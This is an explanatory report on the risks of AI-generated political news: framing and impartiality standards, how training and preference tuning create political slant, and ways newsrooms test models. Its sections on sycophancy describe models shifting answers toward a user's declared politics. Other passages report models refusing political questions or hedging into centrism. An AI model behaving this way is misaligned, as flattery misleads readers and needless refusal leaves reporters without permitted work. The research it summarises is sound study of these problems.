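# Political Nuance and the Risks of AI-Generated Political News

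## What fair political reporting requires and how language models write

Political news covers governments, parties, elections and public policy, and readers get a growing share of it from text written by language models. A language model is a computer system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. They then train it further to give answers that people, or a model imitating them, score highly. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best-known products. Journalists use these products to draft and shorten articles, search engines place AI summaries above their links, and readers ask chatbots what happened in parliament that day.

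Some of the resulting faults, such as a wrong vote count or a quotation from a speech nobody gave, are easy to identify, and an editor can check them against a record. Others are harder to catch because every statement is true but the reader still comes away with the wrong idea. Newspapers had this problem long before computers existed, and editors have terms for it.

### What editors ask of a political story

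In an invented example, a country's Senate votes 52 to 47 on a Tuesday for an immigration bill. The bill would let people who have lived in the country without legal permission for at least ten years pay a $2,000 fine and apply for a work permit. It would also fund 3,000 more border officers. The government's budget office estimates that 1.1 million people would qualify for the permits. Six opposition senators voted in favour, and the lower house has not voted yet.

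Accuracy is the most obvious requirement. A story that gives the count as 54 to 47 is wrong. Attribution means telling the reader who made a statement. The 1.1 million figure is the budget office's estimate, and the story should credit it to that office, just as it should credit the word "amnesty" to whichever senator used it. Context is the information that keeps a true statement from misleading. A reader who learns only that the Senate approved work permits may think people can apply tomorrow, when the bill could still fail in the lower house.

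Framing is the choice of which facts, causes, words and voices a story puts first. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, describe how outlets can cover one event while bringing different values, priorities and causal explanations to the front. Here are three opening sentences for the vote, all of them true:

1. The Senate voted on Tuesday to let an estimated 1.1 million illegal immigrants apply for work permits.
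2. Undocumented immigrants who have lived in the country for ten years or more moved a step closer to work permits on Tuesday, when senators from both parties backed an immigration bill.
3. The Senate voted 52 to 47 on Tuesday to pay for 3,000 more border officers and to fine people living in the country illegally who want a work permit.

The first sentence gives a large number and a label but leaves out the fine and the ten-year rule. The second opens with long-settled residents and cross-party support, and omits the narrow margin and the border officers. Someone reading the third in a hurry could mistake the bill for a crackdown.

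In April 2013 the Associated Press, an American news agency whose Stylebook widely influences other newsrooms, told its writers covering immigration to use "illegal" for actions and never for people, except in essential direct quotations. The same entry barred "undocumented" outside quotations and told writers not to describe people as violating immigration law without attribution. Newsrooms still had not agreed on which terms to use twenty months later, when the *Columbia Journalism Review* published *‘Illegal,’ ‘undocumented,’ or something else?* (2014).

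The first two sentences fail the 2013 rule and the third passes. The third is as tilted as the others, but its tilt comes from order and omission, which a rule about words doesn't cover. Kennedy and colleagues point to the same distinction in BASIL, a dataset of news articles whose annotations separate lexical bias, in the wording, from informational bias, in the selection of facts.

An opening sentence cannot include everything, and most editors would accept the facts in any of several orders as long as the next few sentences supplied the rest. This works only if the reader sees those sentences, and a one-line summary leaves them out.

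Slant is a consistent tilt of a text or a model towards one political side, so one lopsided opening is not enough to show it. A newspaper that opened with the border officers one week and the long-settled residents the next would have made two questionable choices but shown no slant. Finding slant takes many articles and a standard to score them against, and that standard is unreliable because human judges of media bias often disagree.

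### Impartiality and equal space

Impartiality means not favouring one side over another. Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting regulator, put a draft *BBC Online Material Code* (2026) out for consultation in July. It requires "due" impartiality in the BBC's online news, including written text, and defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the item. Under the draft, views need not get equal time or focus, and a story need not include every argument. Ofcom (2019) used almost the same wording to define "due" impartiality for television and radio.

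The draft instead requires the BBC to include an appropriately wide range of significant views on major controversies, give each its due weight, and misrepresent neither views nor facts. During elections, the BBC must take account of a party's past electoral support or its current support when deciding how much coverage to give it, so a party with a third of the vote and a party with one percent would not normally receive the same coverage. The code would bind only the BBC, but its definition is useful to anyone because it identifies what the judgement depends on.

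False balance means wrongly giving two positions equal standing when the evidence does not support them equally. *Can the news ever be impartial?*, a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, argues that during the campaign over Britain's exit from the European Union, the BBC gave the impression that there were sound economic reasons on both sides, when very few economists thought so. The complaint is fair about economics but does not apply to the whole referendum, since a voter could accept the economists' forecast and still want to leave for the sake of self-government.

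The Senate bill raises both kinds of question. Whether people who broke immigration law should get work permits is a question of values on which the country is split, and a story that gave only one answer would be one-sided. How many people would qualify is a question of evidence. If a senator says five million and offers no calculation, the story can report the claim but should not present it as equally well founded as the budget office's figure of 1.1 million. Sentences that mix the two kinds of question cause much of the difficulty in political reporting.

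Ofcom also lets the BBC achieve impartiality across a series of items, as long as the audience can tell that they are linked. A newspaper can likewise run the case for a bill on Monday and the case against it on Tuesday. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question sees only one answer, so any balance has to be within that answer.

### How a language model produces text

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text that includes web pages, books and news articles. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable.

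The usual measure of error for one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. Suppose after the words "a bill to let" a model gives "undocumented" a probability of 0.5 and "illegal" 0.3, and the article in the training data continues with "illegal". The error is −ln 0.3, about 1.20. If the model had given "illegal" a probability of 0.6, the error would have been about 0.51. One article barely changes the model's parameters, but training repeats the adjustment over trillions of tokens.

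The system writes by picking a token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and computing again. A model learns many facts in training, because facts help to predict text, but the writing procedure has no separate step for checking whether a sentence is true or fair. Without instructions, the model will tend to use "illegal" or "undocumented" in much the same way as similar passages in its training text, so a newsroom with a house rule on these terms has to include it in the instructions.

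After this stage, a model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with three more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, then use preference tuning, in which raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts the raters' choices. In the standard formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B)), where *s* is the score, so raters should prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Some developers replace many of the human raters with a model that applies written principles.

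The score therefore reflects what raters liked. For mathematics and programming, developers can also train the model against answers that a computer checks. The fairness of an opening sentence about an immigration bill cannot be checked this way, so developers must rely on the raters' taste or the written principles. Both stages can leave the model with a political tilt.

Neither stage can give the model information about events after training ended, such as a vote held yesterday. For recent events, most chatbots rely on retrieval. The system turns the reader's question into a search, collects passages from the documents it finds, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes its answer as a continuation of this input.

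When chatbots answer questions about news, their errors seem to come more from the search than from the writing. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a test of six chatbots on questions about same-day BBC stories. In 38.8% of the wrong answers, the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the same topic with different facts and answered from that. With the Senate bill, the same mistake would be to use an article about last year's version and report last year's fine. Given a correct source, the chatbots almost always extracted the correct answer. The search can also affect framing, because an answer based on one newspaper's story starts from that newspaper's choice of what to put first.

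### Four uses of a model in political news

What goes wrong depends a good deal on what the model receives and on who reads the result first.

In drafting, a reporter gives the model notes, quotations and perhaps the text of the bill, and asks for an article. The model has to connect this material, and that is when unsupported claims get in. It might add a motive for the six opposition senators, for example, or tidy a quotation until its meaning changes. An editor normally reviews the draft before publication.

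A model summarising a finished article has less occasion to invent facts, but it must omit some, so its selection matters. Kennedy and colleagues note that generated headlines and summaries may shift emphasis or tone even when the facts are intact.

Adding opposing views is a more unusual task because the model must supply what the article lacks. A publisher might want a counter-argument beneath an opinion column, as the Los Angeles Times did in 2025. The model then selects which objection to present as the other side and how strongly to state it, so false balance is always a risk.

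A reader who asks a chatbot about the news provides only the question, which may carry its own framing ("Why did the Senate vote for amnesty?"). Everything else comes from training and retrieval, and no editor sees the answer. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of a yearly international survey run from Oxford, found that among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask whether a news source is reliable. Many news summaries therefore also reach readers without an editor checking them.

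A little under half of the people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the underlying source. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and only 4% of all respondents said they clicked through this often, compared with 19% for search engines. These figures are self-reported.

### How many people get news from AI

A small but growing share of Americans get news from AI chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 20% did so rarely, and 65% never did. In the same survey, 1% named chatbots as their preferred way of getting news.

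Internationally, the Reuters Institute puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% in 2025. The survey reached almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reports from the same data that use was not rising in the UK or the US, whereas Pew found an increase in the US. Pew asked later in the year, and it asked how often people get news from chatbots, while the Reuters Institute asked about the past week. Either difference could explain some of the gap.

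Counts of chatbot users miss people who come across AI text without looking for it. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Many of those searches are unrelated to news, and Google switches its summaries off for some queries about breaking stories. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) gives a narrower measure from a nine-country survey, in which 20% of respondents had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news in the past week. In the same survey, 38% had used generative AI to get information of any kind in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*).

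Estimates of how many Americans get political information from chatbots differ. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) found that about two in ten Americans surveyed in October 2025 had done so in the past week. A year later, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) put the share using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections at 8%. Much of the gap disappears when incidental exposure is excluded, since only a third of the chatbot users in Shin's survey, or roughly 7% of everyone asked, had set out to find information about politics.

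Among Americans aged 18 to 29, 27% had used chatbots for politics in the past week, compared with 11% of those 65 and over. Shin found that weekly use barely differs by party, at 22% among Republicans, 20% among independents and 19% among Democrats, whereas trust in traditional media splits sharply along party lines. Across the markets the Reuters Institute surveyed, people at the political extremes use chatbots for news more than average (16% of those very far to the left and 15% of those very far to the right), probably because they follow the news more closely.

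## Why language models mishandle political questions

A model's political answers can lean left or right because of its training text, the ratings used in preference tuning, the wording of the question or a decision by its developer. Experiments show that training text and the politics a user declares both change the answers. The evidence on preference tuning is mixed, and the idea that training for caution pushes models towards the centre is still largely conjecture.

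### The political mix of the training text

A model learns from its training text how often people argue for a policy and how often they argue against it, just as it learns terms such as "undocumented".

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled six datasets used to train three open models. They had other language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. More than 93% of every sample was neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every sample. The ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1 in the large collections for the first stage of training, and between 4.5 and 6.3 to 1 in two smaller sets for later stages. The labelling models could be biased, but on test articles they missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true gap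 may be wider. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets also leaned left.

The researchers then compared the stance of the documents on eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare, with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice tools. The average correlation was 0.88, but each correlation was based on only eight data points, and one of the three models' correlations was not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues also stress that a correlation cannot show that changing the text would change the model.

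In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued training Llama 2, an open model, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news articles that the government had scripted, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about China more favourably than the original nearly 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democracy.

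The same researchers found such material in CulturaX, a public dataset for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents shared long passages with state-coordinated news, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked official sites would still collect most of the material.

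Training text can therefore shift a model's politics. Researchers do not yet know how much of the left lean in English-language answers comes from the training text, because finding out would require training otherwise identical models on differently balanced text.

### Slant in reward models

If the reward model used in preference tuning has a slant, the slant could spread to everything the language model writes.

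*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models for political bias using 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Three open reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The researchers then trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using material such as school science questions, after removing the little political content they found in it. The new models still scored the left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and dataset.

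The left-leaning statements may have scored higher on climate change partly because they were more accurate. But the gap was also large on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and on taxation the right-leaning statements scored higher. Fulay and colleagues also checked whether quirks of style, such as more negative words in false statements, could explain the result. They found little support for this and left the origin of the slant open.

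A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, so it may inherit that model's slant. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and found that their values differed by base model even when the preference data was the same. Those values are broader than party politics. However, the truthfulness reward models in the 2024 study all started from the Pythia family, and Ceron and colleagues found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Pythia's training text. Their slant may therefore predate the truthfulness training, although Pythia's own answers on policy were too weak and inconsistent to be sure.

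In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with survey answers from 60 groups of Americans and found a different pattern. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and were a worse match for people with more extreme politics. Both studies tested UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference. Fulay and colleagues compared openly partisan statements, while Elle's survey questions also covered science and personal relationships. A claim that reward models lean left is justified only for the kind of text the researchers scored.

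Researchers also disagree about when the lean appears. Santurkar and colleagues (2023, cited by Fulay and colleagues) found that models moved left during this later training. The one model that Ceron and colleagues could follow through every stage leaned the same way from the start, and later training mostly strengthened that lean.

### Training for caution

Developers also train models to avoid giving offence or taking sides on contested questions. A rater who sees a blunt partisan answer next to a hedged one may prefer the hedged one, and the reward model would then learn to score hedging highly. This could explain why models default to writing centrist text when asked for a partisan view, and to labelling partisan text as centrist. A newspaper that asked for a conservative columnist's argument against an immigration bill would get a moderate's argument instead.

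Most of the evidence is indirect. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. Google's Gemini refused to answer any of the questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that the company had added safeguards. When the researchers asked the chatbots to rate each American party from 0 to 100, nearly all of them gave both parties 50 or declined.

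Refusing a quiz is different from softening an article, though. Testing the conjecture properly would require comparing two copies of one model, one with the caution training and one without, and outside researchers rarely have access to both.

### Agreement with the person asking

Models also tend to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this tendency to the data used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of preference tuning. It argues that tuning can amplify a preference for agreement but cannot create one, so the preference must already be in the scores learned from raters.

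Tuning a model on raters' choices can amplify a small preference for agreement. In a made-up example, suppose raters pick the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time. The standard formula scores that answer ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher than the alternative. Tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β*d), where *d* is the gap in scores and β is larger when developers push harder for high scores. If β is 5, a model that used to agree half the time will agree about 73% of the time.

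Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models 500 divisive survey questions, changing only how the asker introduced themselves. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the asker began with "As a conservative Republican", that share fell to between 14% and 43%. When they introduced themselves as a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%.

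The shift was much larger to the right than to the left, partly because a model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move left. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest another reason: a plain quiz question already looks like one written by a left-leaning academic. Even without an introduction, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time when asked which answer the person asking wanted to hear. They almost always named a researcher, pollster or academic when asked who that person was. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, part of the left lean in published tests comes from models agreeing with the academic they assume is asking. But, as they acknowledge, a model's description of who is asking is weak evidence of what produced its answer. The evidence that the introductions changed the answers is stronger, because nothing else in the prompt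 changed.

The same thing happens outside the United States. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to rate 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. They told the models that the user was on the left, that the user was on the right, or nothing about the user's politics. All 21 models shifted their answers towards the user's stated side. The shift was largest on the economy and security, and smallest on democratic institutions and on corruption and justice, where the researchers suspect that safety training limits it.

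Few people state their party before asking about the news. But a reader who asks "Why did the Senate vote for amnesty?" has given a strong hint about their politics, and the model may well respond to it. Neither experiment shows how much a single loaded word would change the answer.

### Knowledge that stops at a date

A model's training text ends on a particular date, called the cut-off. In *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025), six models have cut-offs ranging from March 2023 to March 2025. OpenAI's o1 has a cut-off of October 2023, so its training text predates the November 2024 presidential election, while Claude Opus's training text includes the first weeks of the new administration.

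Without a search, a model relies on the political information in its training text. In the immigration bill example, if the opposition had voted against every earlier version, the model would probably describe Tuesday's vote as a party-line one and miss the six senators who crossed over. A reader from the opposition party could see the error as slant, although only old information caused it. The way models learn is enough to show this without an experiment, but it is unclear how many political errors old information explains. A search can supply the missing information if it finds the right page.

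### The developer's choices

Developers can also change a model's politics on purpose. In July 2025 a user asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, what the biggest threat to Western civilisation was, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised a fix. The next day a new version named low birth rates instead. Brookings also cites a New York Times comparison of Grok's May and July versions, in which answers to more than half the questions moved to the right.

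Such changes are hard to make evenly. Grok moved right on one of the Brookings quizzes, but the other still placed it among "establishment liberals". Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab built to be conservative, scored furthest right on both, but its answers to 42.5% of the questions varied when the researchers repeated them. Truth Social's search tool relied heavily on conservative outlets but still scored on the left in both quizzes.

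Governments can make some of these choices for the developer. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese rules that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models.

### Language and country of origin

The same model can answer a political question differently in another language. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, measured this with 36,000 matching prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. They drew 60 issues from 13,374 news articles, with 30 issues from American coverage of China and 30 from Chinese coverage of the United States. They put each issue, framed three ways, into 100 ordinary writing requests, such as one for a report outline or a letter to a boss.

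Two models from American developers and two from Chinese developers answered every prompt. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each text from entirely positive to entirely negative about the issue and labelled refusals separately. The researchers chose it because its labels best matched human labels on 500 of the texts.

The table combines the mostly positive and entirely positive texts, and does the same for the negative ones. The remaining texts were neutral, apart from a few refusals.

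| Model and developer's country | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 11% positive, 33% negative | 31% positive, 18% negative | 22% positive, 11% negative | 27% positive, 8% negative |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 12% positive, 40% negative | 22% positive, 33% negative | 21% positive, 18% negative | 24% positive, 16% negative |
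| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 16% positive, 34% negative | 38% positive, 15% negative | 14% positive, 19% negative | 17% positive, 30% negative |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 13% positive, 27% negative | 39% positive, 11% negative | 13% positive, 19% negative | 14% positive, 30% negative |

How models write about China depends heavily on the language used. In English, DeepSeek was about as critical of China as GPT-4o-mini, but in Chinese both wrote more positive texts than negative ones. GPT-4o-mini's texts on Xi Jinping's approach to governance were mostly neutral in English and mostly supportive in Chinese.

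Lim and Röttger conclude that English prompts favour the United States and Chinese prompts favour China, but the results on American issues fit this pattern less well. When prompted in Chinese, the two Chinese models became much more negative on these issues, but the two American models became slightly more positive. This may be partly because the labels record the attitude to the issue rather than to the country. One of the "US issues" is closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, so a text that approves of it counts as positive.

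To compare the effects of language and a model's origin, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of labels have the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ. The divergence averaged 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese models. Language mattered more for many Chinese issues, while the model's origin mattered more for several American ones, such as US influence in Latin America. Chinese models were also more favourable or neutral on the treatment of Uyghurs and control over Tibet, while American models were more critical.

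Lim and Röttger tested the effect of language experimentally, by changing the language and keeping the request the same. They could not change a model's country of origin while holding its training data and tuning fixed, so they present the differences by origin as descriptive. A newsroom that publishes in two languages should expect the same model to produce a different slant in each.

Waight and colleagues also studied 37 countries that each contain most of the world's speakers of a language. The less free a country's press, the more favourably commercial models described its government in that language compared with English. This fits their experiment on scripted news, although it is only a correlation.

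*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, covering 19 models and the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model described 3,991 politically relevant people in each of those languages it supported. The first prompt asked only for a description. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how positive that description was. The researchers also tagged each person with political positions, such as support for the European Union, to see which positions the people a model described most positively had in common.

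Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups more positively. The sharpest contrast was between American models working in English and Chinese models working in Chinese. The American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed from each other. Gemini gave higher ratings to people linked to progressive causes, and Grok to people linked to national sovereignty. Among the Chinese models, the ratings from Alibaba's Qwen reflected a more international outlook than those from Baidu's Wenxiaoyan.

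The paper's title goes further than its method can support. Buyl and colleagues did not measure the ideology of anyone at the companies, and they state that they did not set out to find causes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came out closer to Grok than to Gemini, which does not fit well with the simple idea that each model reflects its owner's politics. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so a gap between two models could come from how they rated the descriptions rather than how they wrote them. The study does establish that the popular models the researchers tested in late 2024 differed, often by country and language.

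In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) tested seven small open models. Each model wrote articles from opposing viewpoints and then picked the one it preferred, without being told which was which. All seven chose Democratic articles more often than Republican ones. Another difference by origin appeared on economic headlines, where the Chinese models preferred socialist articles and most of the Western ones had no strong preference.

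### Larger and newer models

The evidence from 2026 gives little reason to expect larger or newer models to be less politically slanted, although they are a safer choice on most tasks. In *Beyond partisan leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 43 models and found that most leaned left or centre-left and that size was a poor guide to their behaviour. Soares and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size and how far it shifted towards the user's position.

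Some results suggest the opposite. Waight and colleagues compared models' Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China. The Chinese answer was more favourable 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude Opus. For OpenAI's models, the figure rose from 73% with GPT-3.5 to 84% with GPT-4o. A larger model may absorb more of its training text, including the propaganda.

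Newer models also have this problem. In the experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel, the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, moved furthest towards the conservative asker's views. The older GPT-4o was the only one of the six models that stayed left of centre on a standard political quiz. Most of the models in these studies came out in 2025 or earlier, so a newsroom would have to test a current model for itself.

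### Whether a neutral standpoint exists

To remove a model's political slant, a developer needs some idea of what a neutral model would look like. Buyl and colleagues doubt that a neutral model can exist. They argue that what counts as neutral is itself a cultural and political judgement, drawing on philosophers including Chantal Mouffe, who thinks democracy needs open competition between political views. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, quotes Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, as saying neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". De Bie would rather protect a variety of models, much as democracies protect a free press, than have regulators enforce one idea of balance.

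Aiming for the political centre does not avoid this problem. A proposal to give work permits to half of the people covered by the immigration bill is itself a political position, with opponents on both sides. The centre in one country may also be the left in another. Giving every opinion equal space fails too, because, as Ceron and colleagues point out, that could include defences of Nazism.

A developer can treat two political sides alike without finding a neutral point between them. Testers can check for this with paired prompts, which are identical except for the side they take. One might ask for the strongest case for an immigration bill and the other for the strongest case against it. If a model writes 600 confident words for the bill and 200 words against it with three warnings attached, the treatment is uneven on any definition of neutrality. Brookings accepts that true neutrality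 is out of reach but still calls for a shared standard for measuring bias, which outsiders could use to check the companies' own tests.

This still requires judgement, because someone has to decide which two requests match. Soares and colleagues kept only the pairs of statements that three models had unanimously sorted into left and right, but could not guarantee that the two sides were equally well put. Equal treatment is also the wrong aim when the dispute is about evidence, because it would create false balance.

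De Bie is right that even a model that presents several viewpoints must choose what to emphasise. Editors make the same choice every day. Under Ofcom's definition of due impartiality, they must make it appropriately, but they don't have to be free of any perspective. De Bie's objection is a good reason to distrust any company that advertises a neutral model, but people can still detect unequal treatment. A more practical problem is that a model can pass a paired test by refusing both requests, which leaves a reporter who needs the two arguments with neither.

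## Testing a model for political slant

Before using a model for political work, a newsroom can test it for slant by giving it a political questionnaire, setting it ordinary writing tasks, sending it paired prompts, or showing its answers to people from different parties. These methods can give conflicting results for the same model, so an editor needs to know what each one measures.

### Political questionnaires

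The Political Compass is a popular online quiz in which people mark how far they agree with statements about economics and society. Researchers give the same statements to a model, make it pick one of the listed answers and plot the result on a left–right scale. The test takes little time or money, and anyone can repeat it.

*Political compass or spinning arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models' answers change with the wording of the questions. Suppose a model agrees with the statement "The Senate was right to pass the immigration bill". If it also agrees that the Senate was wrong to pass it, the model has a habit of agreeing and no measurable view. A questionnaire with only one of the two statements would record that habit as a political position. A careful tester therefore reverses and rephrases every statement, asks each version several times, and counts only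 the positions that stay the same across them.

Even a consistent answer may reveal little about how a model behaves in everyday use. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow part of what people use a chatbot for. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, argues that forced answers bring out a model's underlying tendencies, whereas users are affected by how well the model compensates for them. Reporters, similarly, often write fair stories despite strong opinions. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the model may also infer that an academic is asking and give the answers that person would like.

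Questionnaires are still a reasonable way to notice changes in a model. If its answers to the same 100 statements shift sharply after an update, an editor has good reason to run a slower test.

### Open-ended writing tasks

The slower test is to have the model write the kinds of text people ask it for, then score them. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a large example from Sweden's election year. Researchers gave six models 107 political issues, such as whether to cut taxes, and 77 writing tasks, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. This produced just over 148,000 texts, about three for every combination of model, issue and task. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal, then compared the results with the Swedish parties' campaign positions.

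The models did not favour any one party, and most were near the centre of Swedish politics. GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, wrote mostly neutral texts. Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender.

An American test of the model behind ChatGPT had a very different result. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that the Washington Post asked several models more than two dozen political questions, which researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had designed to resemble those of real users. ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly all of its answers, and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Even Grok used left-leaning arguments more often on average.

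Several differences could explain the gap. The Chalmers researchers measured slant on a scale based on Swedish parties, while the Post used one based on American politics. The Chalmers researchers also scored the stance of a whole text, while the Post looked at which side's arguments appeared in it. The two teams may also have used different versions of the model. American and Swedish editors should give more weight to the test based on their own country's politics.

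Averaging a model's results across issues can hide political slant. A model that wrote left-wing texts on migration and right-wing texts on taxation would score in the middle, although neither set of texts was balanced. Results for each issue are more useful to a newsroom than one overall position.

### Paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. The pairs cover 150 topics, mostly from American politics, and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each pair of answers for even-handedness, meaning whether both had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded whether each answer acknowledged opposing perspectives and whether the tested model refused the request.

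Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). Anthropic treats the top four as roughly level. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation, but GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions can noticeably change the result.

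The published score does not show whether a model favours the left or the right. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation Anthropic released with the test, lists three options for the grader to consider for each pair: answer A is better, answer B is better, or the two are similarly helpful. A pair passes if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half, and the score is the percentage of pairs that pass. Llama 4's 66% therefore means that it failed about a third of its pairs, but the score would be the same whether those failures all favoured one party or were evenly split. Anthropic has published the prompts and the grading instructions, so a newsroom can rerun the test and count how many failures favoured each side.

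Anthropic has kept using the test on new models. In *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) shows how a model can fail, by writing a fuller answer for one side or attaching disclaimers to only one. Opus 5 did this less than the previous model, Opus 4.8, with the largest gains on tasks such as persuasive essays. In Anthropic's own chat product, Opus 5 also acknowledged opposing views in 75.8% of answers, up from 59.5%.

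Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The scores without a system prompt are the relevant ones for a newsroom that builds its own tool on a model, because the tool won't include the chat product's instructions about even-handedness. The newsroom needs to write its own instructions and test the model with them.

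Each of these tests consists of one short request and one answer, so they cannot detect a model that starts out fair and drifts towards the user's side over a long conversation.

### OpenAI's test of loaded questions

In October 2025, OpenAI tested how ChatGPT's models respond to questions with different political slants. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and two emotionally charged, one from each side. On the American border, the charged liberal question contains a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one is based on the claim that the country "is being invaded".

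GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, also graded the answers. It scored each one from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several are legitimate, and refusing without good reason. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the example of a user asking why the United States spends money on "endless wars" instead of healthcare or education. An answer that openly agreed scored 0.67, and one that set out several perspectives scored 0.00.

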